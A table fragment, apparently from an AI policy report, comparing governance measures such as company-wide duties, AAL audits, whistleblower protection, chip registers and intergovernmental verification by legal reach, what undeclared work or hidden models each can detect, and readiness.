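| Duties on the whole company | Partly; the law needs some hold over the parent company | Yes, if the company is honest | Yes, including stored models | Legislators could act now |
| Reports on internal use | Only if the law reaches the foreign work | Yes, if the company is honest | Only once staff use them | Partly in law already |
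| Reports on automated research | Only if the law reaches the foreign work | Yes, where agents do research | Only if they take part in research | Some measures need trials |
| AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits | If the company opens its foreign records | Declared work | Declared models | AAL-1 now; AAL-2 soon |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits | If auditors can account for computing abroad | Declared and much undeclared work | Large hidden training runs, and smaller ones at AAL-4 | Not yet feasible |
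| Whistleblower protection | Partly; staff abroad may lack protection | Yes, if someone speaks up | Yes, if enough people know | Legislators could act now |
| Registers of chips and data centres | Yes, for the hardware | Very little | Capacity to train them, but not the models | Partial |
| Checks by cloud providers | Yes, for rented computing | Very little | Large rented training runs | Partial |
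| Verification between governments | Yes, in countries that agree | In principle | In principle | Early research |
| Graduated enforcement | Only with evidence from the other designs | Encourages disclosure | Encourages disclosure | Legislators could act now |
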